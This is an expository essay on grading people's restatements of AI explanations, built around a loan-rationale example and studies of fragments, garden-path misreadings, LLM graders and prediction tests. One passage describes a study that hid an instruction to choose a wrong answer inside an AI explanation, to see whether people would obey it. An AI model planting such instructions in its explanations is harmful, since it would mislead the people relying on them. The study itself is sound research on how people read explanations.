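A scoring scheme can be careful and reliable without measuring whether people understood the explanation. Qu and colleagues studied a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative. Some of the words it relies on are surprising. For instance, "problems" suggests a positive review, because satisfied customers write things like "no more problems". The 300 participants judged whether such a word suggested a positive or negative review, then listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way. Their score was the share of these situations that were valid.

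This measures only accuracy, so someone who listed one valid situation scored 100%, while someone who listed four valid situations and one invalid one scored 80%. A situation also counted as valid if it fitted the direction the participant had chosen, even if that direction was wrong. For example, a participant who wrongly thought that "problems" pointed to negative reviews could write "I had problems with the battery" and get full marks. The score shows whether people can give a sensible reason for what they believe about the model, but it needs to be read together with whether that belief is correct.

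The results include a good example of people answering correctly without a reason behind the answer. People with no help judged the direction correctly half of the time, no better than guessing. A group that saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word did significantly better, but had difficulty listing valid situations. Groups that saw sample reviews or typical phrases found this easier. The pie chart gave people enough information to answer a closed question, but it contained no reasons they could restate.

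Researchers can count the kinds of ideas in an explanation without marking whether those ideas are correct. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched programs play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of what the programs were doing. The researchers recorded whether each explanation mentioned an action, a goal, a cause, a quantity and so on. One participant wrote that the best number of supply depots is two, which counted as mentioning a quantity whether or not it was correct.

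This suited the researchers' purpose, which was to learn how people naturally explain a program's behaviour. They found that people often referred to a later action that the present one made possible, and they designed their own explanations accordingly. But the counts can't show who understood the game. In the loan case, B would receive the same codes as a person who mentioned the same four features and had the savings right. Wilson and Marsh's count of causal links in explanations of zippers and toilets has the same limitation, because false links counted as much as true ones.

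### Grading how the parts fit together

Programming teachers have a similar problem with students who can read every line of a program without seeing what it is for. To test for this, they show students a short piece of code and ask them to explain in plain English what it does. Suppose the code compares each number in a list with the next and sets a marker to "false" whenever the first is larger. One student describes each of these steps. Another writes that the code checks whether the numbers are in ascending order. Both are correct, but only the second student has shown that she knows what the steps achieve together.

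To grade such answers, teachers often use the SOLO taxonomy, which the psychologists John Biggs and Kevin Collis published in 1982. (The letters stand for "structure of the observed learning outcome".) It has five levels:

| Level | The answer contains | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Prestructural | Nothing relevant | "The bank is unfair" |
| Unistructural | One relevant point | "She missed payments" |
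| Multistructural | Several points side by side | "She missed payments, owes a lot and changed jobs recently" |
| Relational | Points joined into a whole | "Her missed payments counted so heavily because she owes a lot, and her savings couldn't make up for it" |
| Extended abstract | A principle that goes beyond the case | "The model treats some warning signs as serious only in combination" |

Raymond Lister and colleagues applied these levels to programming in *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2006). When they had teachers and students think aloud about short pieces of code, the teachers tended to give relational answers and the students multistructural ones. The students often understood the individual lines, so they would have scored well on a test that counted correct statements about lines.

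A and B would both be multistructural, and C would be relational. But SOLO describes the structure of an answer and doesn't by itself penalise errors. B stays at the same level whether she thinks savings raised or lowered the risk. A fluent person could write a relational answer in which every relation is wrong, for instance by claiming that the debt mattered only because of the missed payments.

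SOLO and coverage can also disagree about short answers. The relational example in the table gives both links and makes it clear that the savings helped, but it omits the high risk, the job, the purpose of the loan and the fact that missed payments mattered most. It would earn three or four units out of eight, about the same as A or B. Brevity works well for code, because "it checks whether the numbers are in order" contains all that a reader needs. A restated rationale needs more detail, because nobody can work out from the links that a short time in the job added 6 points. A tester can use both measures, with idea units to find out which parts people missed and the SOLO level to record whether they connected the parts they included.

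The extended abstract level fits restatement poorly, because an applicant can't know from one decision that the model treats warning signs in general this way. It may do so only for debt and missed payments, so the table's answer at this level goes beyond the evidence.

### Comparing texts by computer

Two raters can score a few hundred restatements in about a week, but a lender that wanted to check every applicant's understanding would need to automate the scoring. The oldest automated method measures how similar the restatement is to the model's explanation, on the assumption that someone who understood the explanation will write something like it.

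If similarity means sharing words, the method fails in an obvious way. Take the sentence "Her savings lowered the risk" and two attempts to restate it:

- "Her savings raised the risk" is false, and shares four of the six different words in the pair of sentences.
- "The money she had put aside counted in her favour" is correct, and shares two of thirteen.

The method scores the false sentence higher, 67% to 15%. It does even worse with links, whose meaning depends on word order. "The missed payments mattered because of the debt" and "the debt mattered because of the missed payments" contain the same words, so a program that counts words treats them as identical.

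Newer programs turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the lists. Texts with related meanings get similar numbers, so the program can recognise that "money put aside" means "savings". But it learns this from the words that usually appear around each word, and "raised" and "lowered" appear in much the same contexts. A sentence that reverses the original's meaning is still about the same subject, so it may be scored as very similar.

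If a restatement shares a very high proportion of its words with the rationale, that suggests the person copied it, while very low similarity suggests she wrote about something else. Either result is a reason for a person to review the restatement, but not a reason to give or refuse credit for a particular unit.

### Language models as graders

It is better to have the program judge each idea unit, as a person would. One way is to check whether the answer implies the unit, contradicts it or does neither. BART, a language model that is small by today's standards, can estimate whether one text follows from another. Qu and colleagues used it to find words that would surprise people, not to grade answers. They had it judge whether words sounded positive or negative, and its results for 600 words had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements.

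A correlation this high is encouraging, but a scorer needs a figure that also detects consistent bias. If the program had rated every word 20 points too positive, the correlation would have been the same. A grader with this fault would rank the answers well but pass far too many people. Kappa, or a count of each kind of disagreement, would reveal the problem.

A modern language model can follow the whole scoring guide. The tester gives it the eight units, the rules for doubtful cases and one restatement. The model labels each unit as correct, wrong or not mentioned, and copies out the words that justify the label so that a person can check it quickly. For example, A doesn't mention the condition about debt, so a model that credits A with it will have no words to copy.

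Owen Henkel and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), had GPT-4 mark schoolchildren's short answers in science and history. Its kappa was 0.70, compared with 0.75 for human markers. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and may well do better. But short factual answers mostly resemble the simple units in the loan list, so good agreement on them doesn't show that a model can tell a correctly stated condition from a reversed one.

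The tester can find out by having people score a random sample of the same answers. Suppose the sample shows that the model credits the condition about debt in 95% of the answers that state it and, mistakenly, in 20% of those that don't. If 30% of readers of the old rationale and 50% of readers of the new one truly state the condition, the model will report:

- old rationale: 0.95 × 30% + 0.20 × 70% = 42.5%
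- new rationale: 0.95 × 50% + 0.20 × 50% = 57.5%

Both figures are too high, and the improvement appears to be 15 points when it is 20. Since the tester knows both rates, she can recover the true figure by subtracting 20% from the reported figure and dividing by the difference between the rates (95% − 20% = 75%). For the old rationale, this gives (42.5% − 20%) ÷ 0.75 = 30%, the true figure.

The correction works only if the model makes the same errors with both groups, and it may not. If the new rationale uses the phrase "only because", its readers will probably repeat the phrase more often, including those who attach it to the wrong feature, and a careless grader may credit them for it. So the human sample has to include enough answers from each group to compare the error rates. The correction can't be applied to an individual applicant, so a person should look at any answer that the model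 fails.

### Rebuilding the original from the answer

Programming teachers can grade a student's description of code by turning it back into a program instead of comparing it with another text. A language model writes the program from the description, without seeing the original code, and the computer runs it on test cases. If the student wrote that the code checks whether a list is in ascending order, the rebuilt program should accept 2, 5, 9 and reject 5, 2, 9. If the student mistakenly wrote "descending", the program would fail the tests, even though the description differs from a correct one by a single word.

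In *Code Generation Based Grading* (2024), David Smith and Craig Zilles tested this method on old exam answers and found that it agreed moderately well with human graders. The disagreements were mainly over students who had described the code line by line. The human graders wanted students to state the code's purpose, while the method was more lenient because a model can turn a complete list of steps back into a working program even if the student didn't understand what the steps were for.

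A loan rationale has no program to run, but a tester can adapt the same idea by giving a language model only the applicant's restatement and asking it questions that the rationale answers. For example, the tester could ask whether the missed payments would have counted as heavily if the applicant's debt had been 25% of her income. The model can work out from C's restatement that they would not. It can't tell from A's, which doesn't mention debt, or from B's, which lists debt as one more reason. If the tester also asked whether the savings helped, B's restatement would lead the model to the wrong conclusion.

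The method's weakness is that the language model may be able to answer the questions without the restatement. Its training data includes a great deal about lending, so it could guess that missed payments look worse when a borrower is deep in debt, and A would get credit for that guess. The tester can check for this by asking the same questions without the restatement. Any question the model still answers correctly is useless for grading, and the tester should replace it with one about a detail that nobody could guess, such as the 40% threshold.

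## When people restate only fragments

A scorer can easily overrate an answer made of correct pieces that the writer never joined. Compare two restatements of the loan rationale:

- "Missed payments, 22 points. Debt is over 40% of income. There was something about a short time in the job, and savings too."
- "Her missed payments hurt her mainly because she was already deep in debt, and her savings were too small to make up for it."

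The list is a fragment answer, meaning that it repeats pieces of the rationale without the links between them. The other answer is a summary. It is about the same length and leaves out more detail, including the numbers and the job, but it keeps both links. A listener could therefore work out from the summary, but not from the list, that the missed payments would have counted for less if the applicant had owed less.

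One way to tell them apart is to rearrange the parts. The pieces of the list can go in any order without changing what it tells the listener. If the debt and the missed payments in the summary change places around "because", the sentence becomes false. Answers A and B from the scoring examples were fragments by this test, and C was a summary. (On the SOLO levels, a list like this one is multistructural.)

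"Fragment" describes the answer, not how much the person understood. Someone who understood the whole rationale may write a list because she is tired or thinks the tester wants one.

### Where fragments come from

Some people restate only fragments because they read only part of the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had online participants predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice from a student's record, then saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% didn't follow the instruction.

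That doesn't mean 87% of people ignore explanations, because Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. It came with the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed, so people had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

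Skimming didn't seem to hurt people's decisions either. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75% of the time, versus 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people spent longer on hard cases. People who know they will have to restate an explanation have more reason to read all of it, so a restatement test may produce fewer of these fragments than ordinary use, where an applicant might stop reading the letter at "missed payments".

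Other readers finish the text but retain only one phrase that sounds familiar or convincing. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers the language model GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, sometimes with its explanation, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. The volunteers also wrote a short reason for each prediction. These reasons show what people took from the explanations, although they weren't restatements.

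When explanations helped, people typically quoted or paraphrased a key phrase and applied it to the new question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer concluded that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school. But people sometimes relied on a plausible detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer. One volunteer reasoned that because an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would answer that police work is dangerous. Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each pattern is. With the explanations, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their predictions hardly improved.

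Whether quoting a phrase suggests poor understanding therefore depends on whether the phrase matters. In the loan rationale, "above 40% of your income" matters because it determines how much the missed payments count. "Short time in the job" will sound familiar to anyone who has applied for a loan, but it accounts for only 6 points.

People can appear to restate a link between two parts of an explanation when they have only copied its words. Suppose an applicant copies "they count this heavily only because your debt is above 40% of your income" from the rationale into her answer. A scorer looking for the condition will find it, but if someone asked her what "they" refers to, she might wrongly say her debts.

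People may also connect the pieces they remember with explanations of their own. An applicant who recalls missed payments, high debt and some savings might write that she missed the payments because she owed so much, and that she should have used her savings to pay them. Her account is sensible and coherent, but neither claim is in the rationale. There, her debt only affects how heavily the model counted the missed payments.

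*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) suggests that people easily see connections that aren't there. Eighty participants read a language model's step-by-step reasoning and had to identify which steps depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when a substantial majority agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. The correct answers depended on how the model actually worked, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that someone misread the text. Still, the result matters to anyone writing a list of idea units, because a link that seems obvious to most readers can be wrong.

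### Misreadings that survive a paraphrase

Psychologists can produce a similar mixture of right and wrong pieces with a single sentence: "While Anna bathed the baby spit up on the bed." Most people first think that Anna bathed the baby. Then they reach "spit up", whose subject can only be the baby, so Anna must have been bathing herself. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads readers to the wrong interpretation at first.

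Many readers who initially misread a sentence correct only part of their mistake. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) asked yes-or-no questions about sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran through the woods." Readers correctly answered that the deer ran through the woods nearly 90% of the time, but close to 60% of the time they also answered that the man hunted the deer, which doesn't follow from the sentence. Critics objected that the question itself might have suggested this idea.

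To avoid this problem, Patson, Darowski and colleagues had people paraphrase the sentences instead (*Lingering Misinterpretations in Garden-Path Sentences*, 2009). Fifty students each read 24 garden-path sentences mixed with 72 others. After reading a sentence, they pressed a key that removed it from the screen, then typed its meaning. The researchers told them not to repeat the sentence and encouraged them to use synonyms. Half of the garden-path sentences had a comma after the verb ("While Anna bathed, the baby..."), which removes the ambiguity. Two assistants who didn't know which sentences had commas sorted the paraphrases and agreed closely (kappa 0.90).

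| Paraphrase | Without the comma | With the comma |
|---|---|---|
| Half-corrected: "Anna bathed the baby and it spit up on the bed" | 72% | 29% |
| Correct: "The baby spit up on the bed while Anna took a bath" | 21% | 62% |
| Anything else | 7% | 9% |

The half-corrected paraphrase is fluent and mentions everything in the original, so a scorer who looked only for Anna, the bath, the baby and the bed would give it full marks. The students had no question to mislead them, so their paraphrases are clearer evidence of a misreading than answers to a yes-or-no question would be.

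When Patson and colleagues added a comma, the rate fell from 72% to 29%. The ambiguity therefore accounts for only 43 points of the original figure. Some of the remaining 29% were probably reasonable guesses, since a man who is hunting has to be hunting something, and a deer is an obvious candidate. With the comma in place, students made this addition in 38% of paraphrases for verbs like "hunted" but only 19% for verbs like "bathed".

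Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, looked more closely at the effect of plausibility. Participants correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of questions about the possible misreading, such as whether the man hunted the deer, averaged over several versions of the sentences. Changing the deer to a child, which is much less likely to be hunted, improved accuracy more than reordering the sentence to remove the ambiguity. People apparently used what they know about hunting to fill in what the sentence left open.

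People misread garden-path sentences in different ways. Ceháková and Chromý (2023), in *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, ran four experiments in Czech, some with open-ended questions. In most cases, participants reached a coherent interpretation that fitted the sentence. Sometimes they held several interpretations of different parts at once, or reached no coherent interpretation. Researchers disagree about the cause of these misreadings. Some think readers never finish correcting the sentence's structure, and others think they finish but fail to discard their original interpretation.

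Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers often settle for an interpretation that is "good enough". *Good enough processing*, a review of research on this idea, adds that how deeply people read also depends on what they have to do with the text. It reports that people often misread "The dog was bitten by the man" as if the dog had done the biting. They recognise the two participants and the event, but link them in the usual way.

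These sentences are much stranger than anything a lender would send, and one sentence is very different from a whole rationale. But readers of the loan rationale may also have to correct a first impression. They read first that missed payments raised the risk by 22 points, and only then that the payments counted this heavily because of the debt. A reader may take 22 points as the fixed effect of missed payments and still believe this after reading the condition. She might then write that missed payments add 22 points and high debt makes things worse. If many people did this, the developer could put the condition first: "Because your debt is above 40% of your income, your missed payments counted more heavily than they otherwise would, and raised the risk by 22 points."

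### Fragments in accounts of a loan model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked people to describe how a loan model worked overall after seeing explanations of single decisions. Participants played private lenders on a lending website and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's predicted risk of default. The model used seven facts about the borrower and the loan, and the table coloured each fact red if it had raised the predicted risk and blue if it had lowered it. Participants could see the exact SHAP figure for each fact, load more requests, and try invented ones.

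Forty participants, recruited through a university mailing list, did the study under supervision on a video call. Another 107 did it online by themselves. After exploring the table, everyone wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions, guided by three questions. They then took an eight-question prediction test. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 1 meant they could name the features, 4 meant they understood the features' relative importance, and 7 meant they also understood how features interacted.

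| | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating after exploring the table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Average rating after writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Share who lowered their rating after writing | 48% | 25% |
| Average time spent writing | 10.9 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Average score on the prediction test | 2.85 of 8 | 2.66 of 8 |

The drop in people's ratings of their own understanding after writing was statistically significant in the supervised group but not online. The supervised result fits the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues think writing corrects people's opinion of their understanding only if people put in enough effort, and the supervised group spent longer writing. But the two groups came from different places, and the online group had an extra task at the start, so effort may not be the whole reason. Most people online lowered their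 ratings only after seeing their test results, when 67% did.

Guessing would have averaged 1.86 correct predictions, so both groups did only about one question better than chance. They had rated themselves around the middle of the scale, which implied they understood the relative importance of the features.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how fragments form. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. When the table contradicted their expectations, they looked for a memorable example, and some of these examples were what Chromik and colleagues call "fragmented insights". One participant said "self-employed in rural areas are high risk. That does not make sense", but overlooked the effect of another feature, such as gender. When writing their accounts, some participants reconstructed the model's behaviour from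 these examples and from the colours they remembered.

If fragments form while people are still exploring, better writing instructions won't do much to prevent them. But this evidence comes from only six people. Chromik and colleagues also reported no correctness scores for the 147 written accounts, so their results don't show how many were fragmentary or wrong. Low prediction scores suggest that many people's understanding was incomplete, but they don't show what those people wrote.

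The task was also harder than restating a rationale, because participants had to work out the model's general behaviour from individual cases. A person given a full rationale doesn't have to discover the links herself, so she may produce fewer fragments.

### How fragments mislead the scorer

A scorer who knows the rationale well may supply links that the writer left out. If the applicant writes "missed payments and high debt", the scorer may read the condition that connects the two into the word "and". She could do this without noticing, particularly after marking a hundred answers that did state the condition. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, and a clear rule for scoring ambiguous answers would reduce it.

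Patson and colleagues had a rule for unclear paraphrases. "Anna bathed the baby and she spit up on the bed" doesn't make clear who spat up, so the assistants put answers like this in a separate category instead of deciding what the writer had meant. They did the same with answers that repeated the original construction. Only 4% of paraphrases ended up in this category, which also included sentences that people couldn't recall, so the rule removed very little data. In the loan example, the scorer could likewise record "the missed payments and the debt together" as unclear. Half credit would make the answer look like partial knowledge, when the writer may know all of the condition or none of it.

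Scorers can also give credit for a word that suggests knowledge without showing it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants practised predicting how an AI would sort cases into two classes, then described the pattern they thought it was using. The researchers marked each description as correct, incorrect or missing. A few people whose descriptions were marked correct scored below 80% on the prediction test. The researchers suggest that very short answers may partly explain this, because a coder can mark a brief mention of "peaks" as correct even if the writer hasn't fully understood the rule. Similarly, an applicant in the loan case may remember "40%" because the number stood out, without knowing what it does.

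Conversely, a scorer may mistake a short answer for ignorance. An experienced credit analyst might write "arrears only bite at high debt; savings too small", which contains both links in nine words. It looks careless next to a well-written paragraph about the applicant's unfortunate circumstances, and a scorer who marks on general impression could easily prefer the paragraph.

A scorer who fills in missing links between fragments or rewards keywords can pass people who haven't understood the explanation, and penalising short answers can fail people who have. These errors can cancel out in a group average. If 50 of 100 people understand the rationale, and the scorer wrongly passes 15 and wrongly fails another 15, the pass rate is still the correct 50%, even though 30 people have the wrong result.

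### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to pass a restatement only if it includes both links, so that a list of features fails however long it is. A copied explanation would still pass, because the original wording includes the condition.

Requiring every link can also be harsh, even if the rationale has only a few. Suppose that people who understand the loan rationale each have an 80% chance of mentioning each of its two links, independently. Only 64% will mention both, so the test will fail more than a third of the people who understood. Accepting one link would pass 96% of them, but it would also pass people who understood only the trade-off.

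Counting false claims helps catch invented stories. If the applicant writes that she missed payments because she owed so much, that counts against her, even though it makes her answer more coherent. But the count favours people who write little. An answer like "Missed payments, debt, savings" makes very few claims, so there is little in it that could be false. The scorer also needs a rule for additions that are reasonable but don't follow from the text, like the idea that the man hunted the deer. If the applicant adds that lenders dislike missed payments, she is probably right, and the scorer can record this as background knowledge.

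A neutral follow-up question lets people who wrote a list show that they know more. If the applicant mentions missed payments and debt, the interviewer can ask, "How do those two fit together?" The question doesn't reveal the answer, because it uses only what she has already mentioned. The credit analyst could explain his shorthand, and someone who copied the condition would have to explain it without the original wording.

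The question still implies that debt and missed payments are linked, and a quick-witted person can invent a link on the spot. To check for this, the interviewer can also ask about two features that the rationale doesn't link, such as the savings and the short time in the job. A good answer is that each affected the risk separately, in opposite directions. Someone who confidently describes a link between these two may have invented the first one too. The interviewer should ask everyone these questions, because asking only the people with weak answers would give them a second chance that others didn't get.

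A comparison group that never saw the explanation shows how much people could have written without it. These participants receive the applicant's details and the model's output, then write down why they think the model rated her a high risk. Suppose 45% of people who read the explanation state the condition about debt, and 20% of the comparison group guess it. If reading the explanation doesn't stop anyone from making that guess, the explanation accounts for only 25 of the 45 percentage points.

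Hong and Roth's study shows why such a baseline is useful, although it measured predictions rather than restatements. Volunteers predicted 63.4% of GPT-4's answers correctly with explanations and 61.4% without them. Without the second figure, the first might have seemed a fair success for the explanations. A comparison group corrects only the average score, so if an applicant states the condition, the tester still can't know whether she read it or would have guessed it anyway. Scorers may also recognise the comparison group from phrases like "I suppose", so the instructions should ask both groups to write plain statements.

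A tester can learn more about where an answer came from by changing the explanation. Half the readers get the original loan rationale, and the others get a version in which missed payments count this heavily only because the applicant started her job recently. A careful reader of the altered version will mention the job, while someone relying on general ideas about lending will probably still mention debt. The tester can also shuffle the numbers between features. If savings now have the largest effect, a reader who still names missed payments didn't get that answer from the explanation.

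The change has to be plausible. If the tester alters the explanation so that savings raised the risk by 22 points, a careful reader may assume a printing error and silently correct it, which would make her look as if she hadn't read the explanation. The hidden instruction in the study by Spillner and colleagues had a related problem, because obeying it meant choosing an answer that people knew was wrong. The study also shows that position matters. If the tester puts the change where people have little reason to look, nearly everyone will miss it, and the result won't distinguish careful readers from careless ones.

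Altering the explanation won't reveal copying, because someone who copies will reproduce the new condition as readily as the old one. The tester also needs to ask a follow-up question. A lender can't send real applicants a false account of their own cases, so it would have to use invented applicants and tell participants afterwards what it had changed.

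## Restating an explanation and predicting the model

A tester can find out whether an applicant merely copied the sentence about debt by asking her what the model would do if the debt were small. But if the tester can ask that, the restatement may be unnecessary. People mostly want to understand a model so that they can predict what it will do. The applicant wants to know what will happen if she pays off some debt, and the loan officer wants to know which files the model will get wrong. If that is the purpose, the tester could just check whether people predict the model's output correctly.

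Prediction tests are also easy to mark. The tester gets the correct answers by running the model, so she doesn't have to list idea units or decide what earns half credit, and a computer can score the responses. People who write badly are not at a disadvantage. Copying from the explanation hardly helps, since a letter about one applicant doesn't contain the model's output for another.

However, a scorer compares a restatement with the rationale, and a prediction with what the model does. If the rationale describes the model correctly, someone who understands it and can apply it should do well on both tests. But people can also do well on one and badly on the other.

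### Three kinds of prediction question

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, distinguish three tasks. In forward prediction, which they call simulation, a person gets the inputs and the explanation and works out the output. In verification, she also gets a proposed output and judges whether it fits the explanation. In counterfactual prediction, she gets a case with its output and says whether changing one input would make a difference. For the loan, the questions might be:

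| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | A new applicant has never missed a payment, owes 20% of her income and has had the same job for ten years. Her savings and the purpose of her loan match the first applicant's. Will the model put her risk above or below 63%? | Below |
| Verification | Another applicant differs from the first only in that his debt is 25% of his income. A colleague claims that the model put his risk at 63% too. Does that fit the explanation? | No |
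| Counterfactual prediction | If the first applicant's debt had been 25% of her income, would the model have put her risk at about 51%, clearly lower or clearly higher? | Clearly lower |

Of these, only the counterfactual question tests whether people understood the condition about debt. Anyone who knows a little about lending can answer the forward question, and the verification question requires only knowing that debt raised the risk. On the counterfactual question, a reader who overlooked the condition will subtract only the debt's 12 points and choose 51%. A forward question about a new applicant with the same missed payments and little debt would work just as well. Someone who guesses has a one in three chance of getting one such question right but only a 1 in 81 chance of getting four right, so the tester needs to ask several.

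The tester should get the correct answers by entering the altered application into the model, rather than from the letter. If the model returns 51%, the letter is wrong about the condition, and people who believed it will get the question wrong because of the letter's error.

Participants in the experiments by Lage and colleagues used sets of rules to work out which meals or medicines would suit various aliens. Because the aliens were fictional, participants could not rely on what they already believed. Of 900 recruits, 367 qualified for the analysis, mainly by answering enough practice questions correctly. Counterfactual questions were the hardest. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them correctly than to answer forward questions correctly, and the regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were between 31% and 82% lower, depending on the experiment.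 A developer who tests one explanation with forward questions and another with counterfactual questions could therefore judge the second explanation worse only because its questions were harder.

The rules stayed on the screen and always contained the answer, so participants only had to apply them. A loan rationale, however, covers one decision and may not determine what the model does with a very different applicant. Prediction questions about it should therefore stay close to that case, or they will test people on information the letter didn't contain.

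### Skill without words, and words without skill

*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) provides the best-known evidence that people can use a system without being able to answer questions about it. In one of the tasks, people ran a simulated sugar factory. They chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to keep production at 9,000 tons.

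Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule that determined production, which participants didn't know:

new production = 2 × workers − previous production

Here production is measured in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds, and both must be between 1 and 12. If the factory has just produced 6,000 tons and the participant employs 900 workers, it next produces 12,000 tons, because 2 × 9 − 6 = 12. On about two thirds of the trials, the computer also added or subtracted 1,000 tons at random, so anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons counted as on target.

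Across three experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but not at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved people's answers, but it improved their control only when they also talked aloud while doing the task. Talking aloud without instruction improved neither.

These results suggest that a loan officer with years of practice might work well with a model she can't describe, and that someone who has just read a good description might not be able to work with it. But the questions in the sugar factory weren't restatements. They gave a level of production and a new number of workers, and asked what the factory would produce next, so they were themselves a kind of prediction test. The study therefore separates controlling a system from predicting its next step. (Later researchers have sometimes asked people about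 their strategy, according to *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions*, which is closer to a restatement.)

The 1984 study also found that people who controlled the factory better were worse at answering the questions. Some psychologists took this as evidence of two competing ways of learning, one conscious and one not. Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Someone who reaches 9,000 tons and keeps employing 900 workers will mostly see production stay near 9,000. She never finds out what 400 workers would do at 3,000 tons, but the questions covered the whole range of workforce and production levels. Someone who keeps missing the target sees much more of that range, which helps her answer the questions.

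They tested this with 38 students in Bonn, who had two blocks of 30 attempts. The students hit the target about 8 times in the first block and 9 in the second, then answered about 5 of 12 questions correctly. Guessing would have given at most 3. As predicted, students who controlled production better had seen fewer different changes in it, and students who had seen more of these changes answered more questions correctly. This explains the negative correlation, but not why instruction improved people's answers without improving their control.

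The same thing could happen with a lending model. A loan officer who handles only ordinary applications can become very good at predicting the model's decisions on them without knowing anything about how it treats a self-employed applicant with large savings. A prediction test of only ordinary applications wouldn't reveal this gap.

### Predicting an AI and naming its rule

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* is more direct evidence, because its 200 participants both predicted an AI's decisions and described the pattern they thought it used. They saw wavy curves, each with a heatmap showing which part had mattered to the AI's decision. The AI assigned a curve to class A if that part was a peak and to class B if it was a valley. Each curve had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the important part, but they had to work out the rule themselves.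 They practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback.

The researchers generated the curves and classified them by the rule, without a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would highlight. This let them make some heatmaps less accurate by shifting the highlighted area sideways. One group's heatmaps overlapped completely with the part of the curve that mattered, and the other groups' overlapped by 85%, 70% or 55%.

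| Overlap | Average share of correct predictions | Named the rule | Named the rule and predicted at least 80% correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 12 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 8 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 0 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 0 |

Of the people shown fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly. Someone guessing would do this about 1 time in 170, so nearly all of them must have learned something. Only 12 of the 23 named the rule. Another 9 described a different pattern, such as the overall trend of the curve, and 2 reported no pattern. From the descriptions alone, the researchers would have concluded that almost half of these 23 people hadn't understood the AI.

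Of the 37 people across all four groups who named the rule, 17 still predicted fewer than 80% of the decisions correctly. Most of the 17 had inaccurate heatmaps, which may be part of the reason. Someone can know that peaks mean class A but apply the rule to the wrong peak because the heatmap points slightly to one side. In that case, their description is a better guide to what they understand than their predictions are.

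The mismatch also has more mundane possible explanations. People may have recognised the right shapes without being able to put the pattern into words, and the coders may have given credit for a vague mention of peaks. The two coders initially agreed on 86.5% of the descriptions (kappa 0.745), so some descriptions were hard to judge. Participants also had to discover the rule without a written rationale, whereas a reader of the loan letter only has to follow one. The gap between describing and predicting may be smaller for people who are given written reasons.

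People's own ratings would not have been enough to show whether they understood the AI. In the group with 55% overlap, whose predictions were hardly better than guessing, 37% still agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% of those shown fully correct heatmaps.

### Do explanations help people predict?

Many explanations have failed when prediction was the test of understanding. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 people guessed whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. After each guess, they edited the review to make the model less sure of its classification, without changing what the review said about the stay. They could watch the model's output change as they typed. In the training rounds, most groups also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model's output. The researchers removed the highlights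 in the test rounds, partly because a visible explanation can give away the output.

On average, each group guessed between 53% and 61% of the classifications correctly, and none of the explanations improved this significantly. This held even for a simple model that only added up weights for individual words. Arora and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar results. In one, people could predict a model of house prices that used two features, but not one that used eight.

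Yet some of the explanations had taught people something. The most useful kind combined highlights with lists of the words that most strongly suggested each class. People who had seen these lists in training reversed the classification of BERT, the more complex of the two models, in 32% of the test reviews, compared with 12% for people who had seen no explanations. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations without grasping how the model combines them. Such a person can change a telltale word but can't weigh up a whole review, and would probably write a fragment answer if asked to restate what they knew about the model.

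Other studies have had mixed results. Papantonis and Belle found that people with explanations scored half a point higher, out of two, at predicting a salary model's output. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained only two percentage points when predicting GPT-4's output. Chromik and colleagues' participants, who all had explanations, did barely better than chance.

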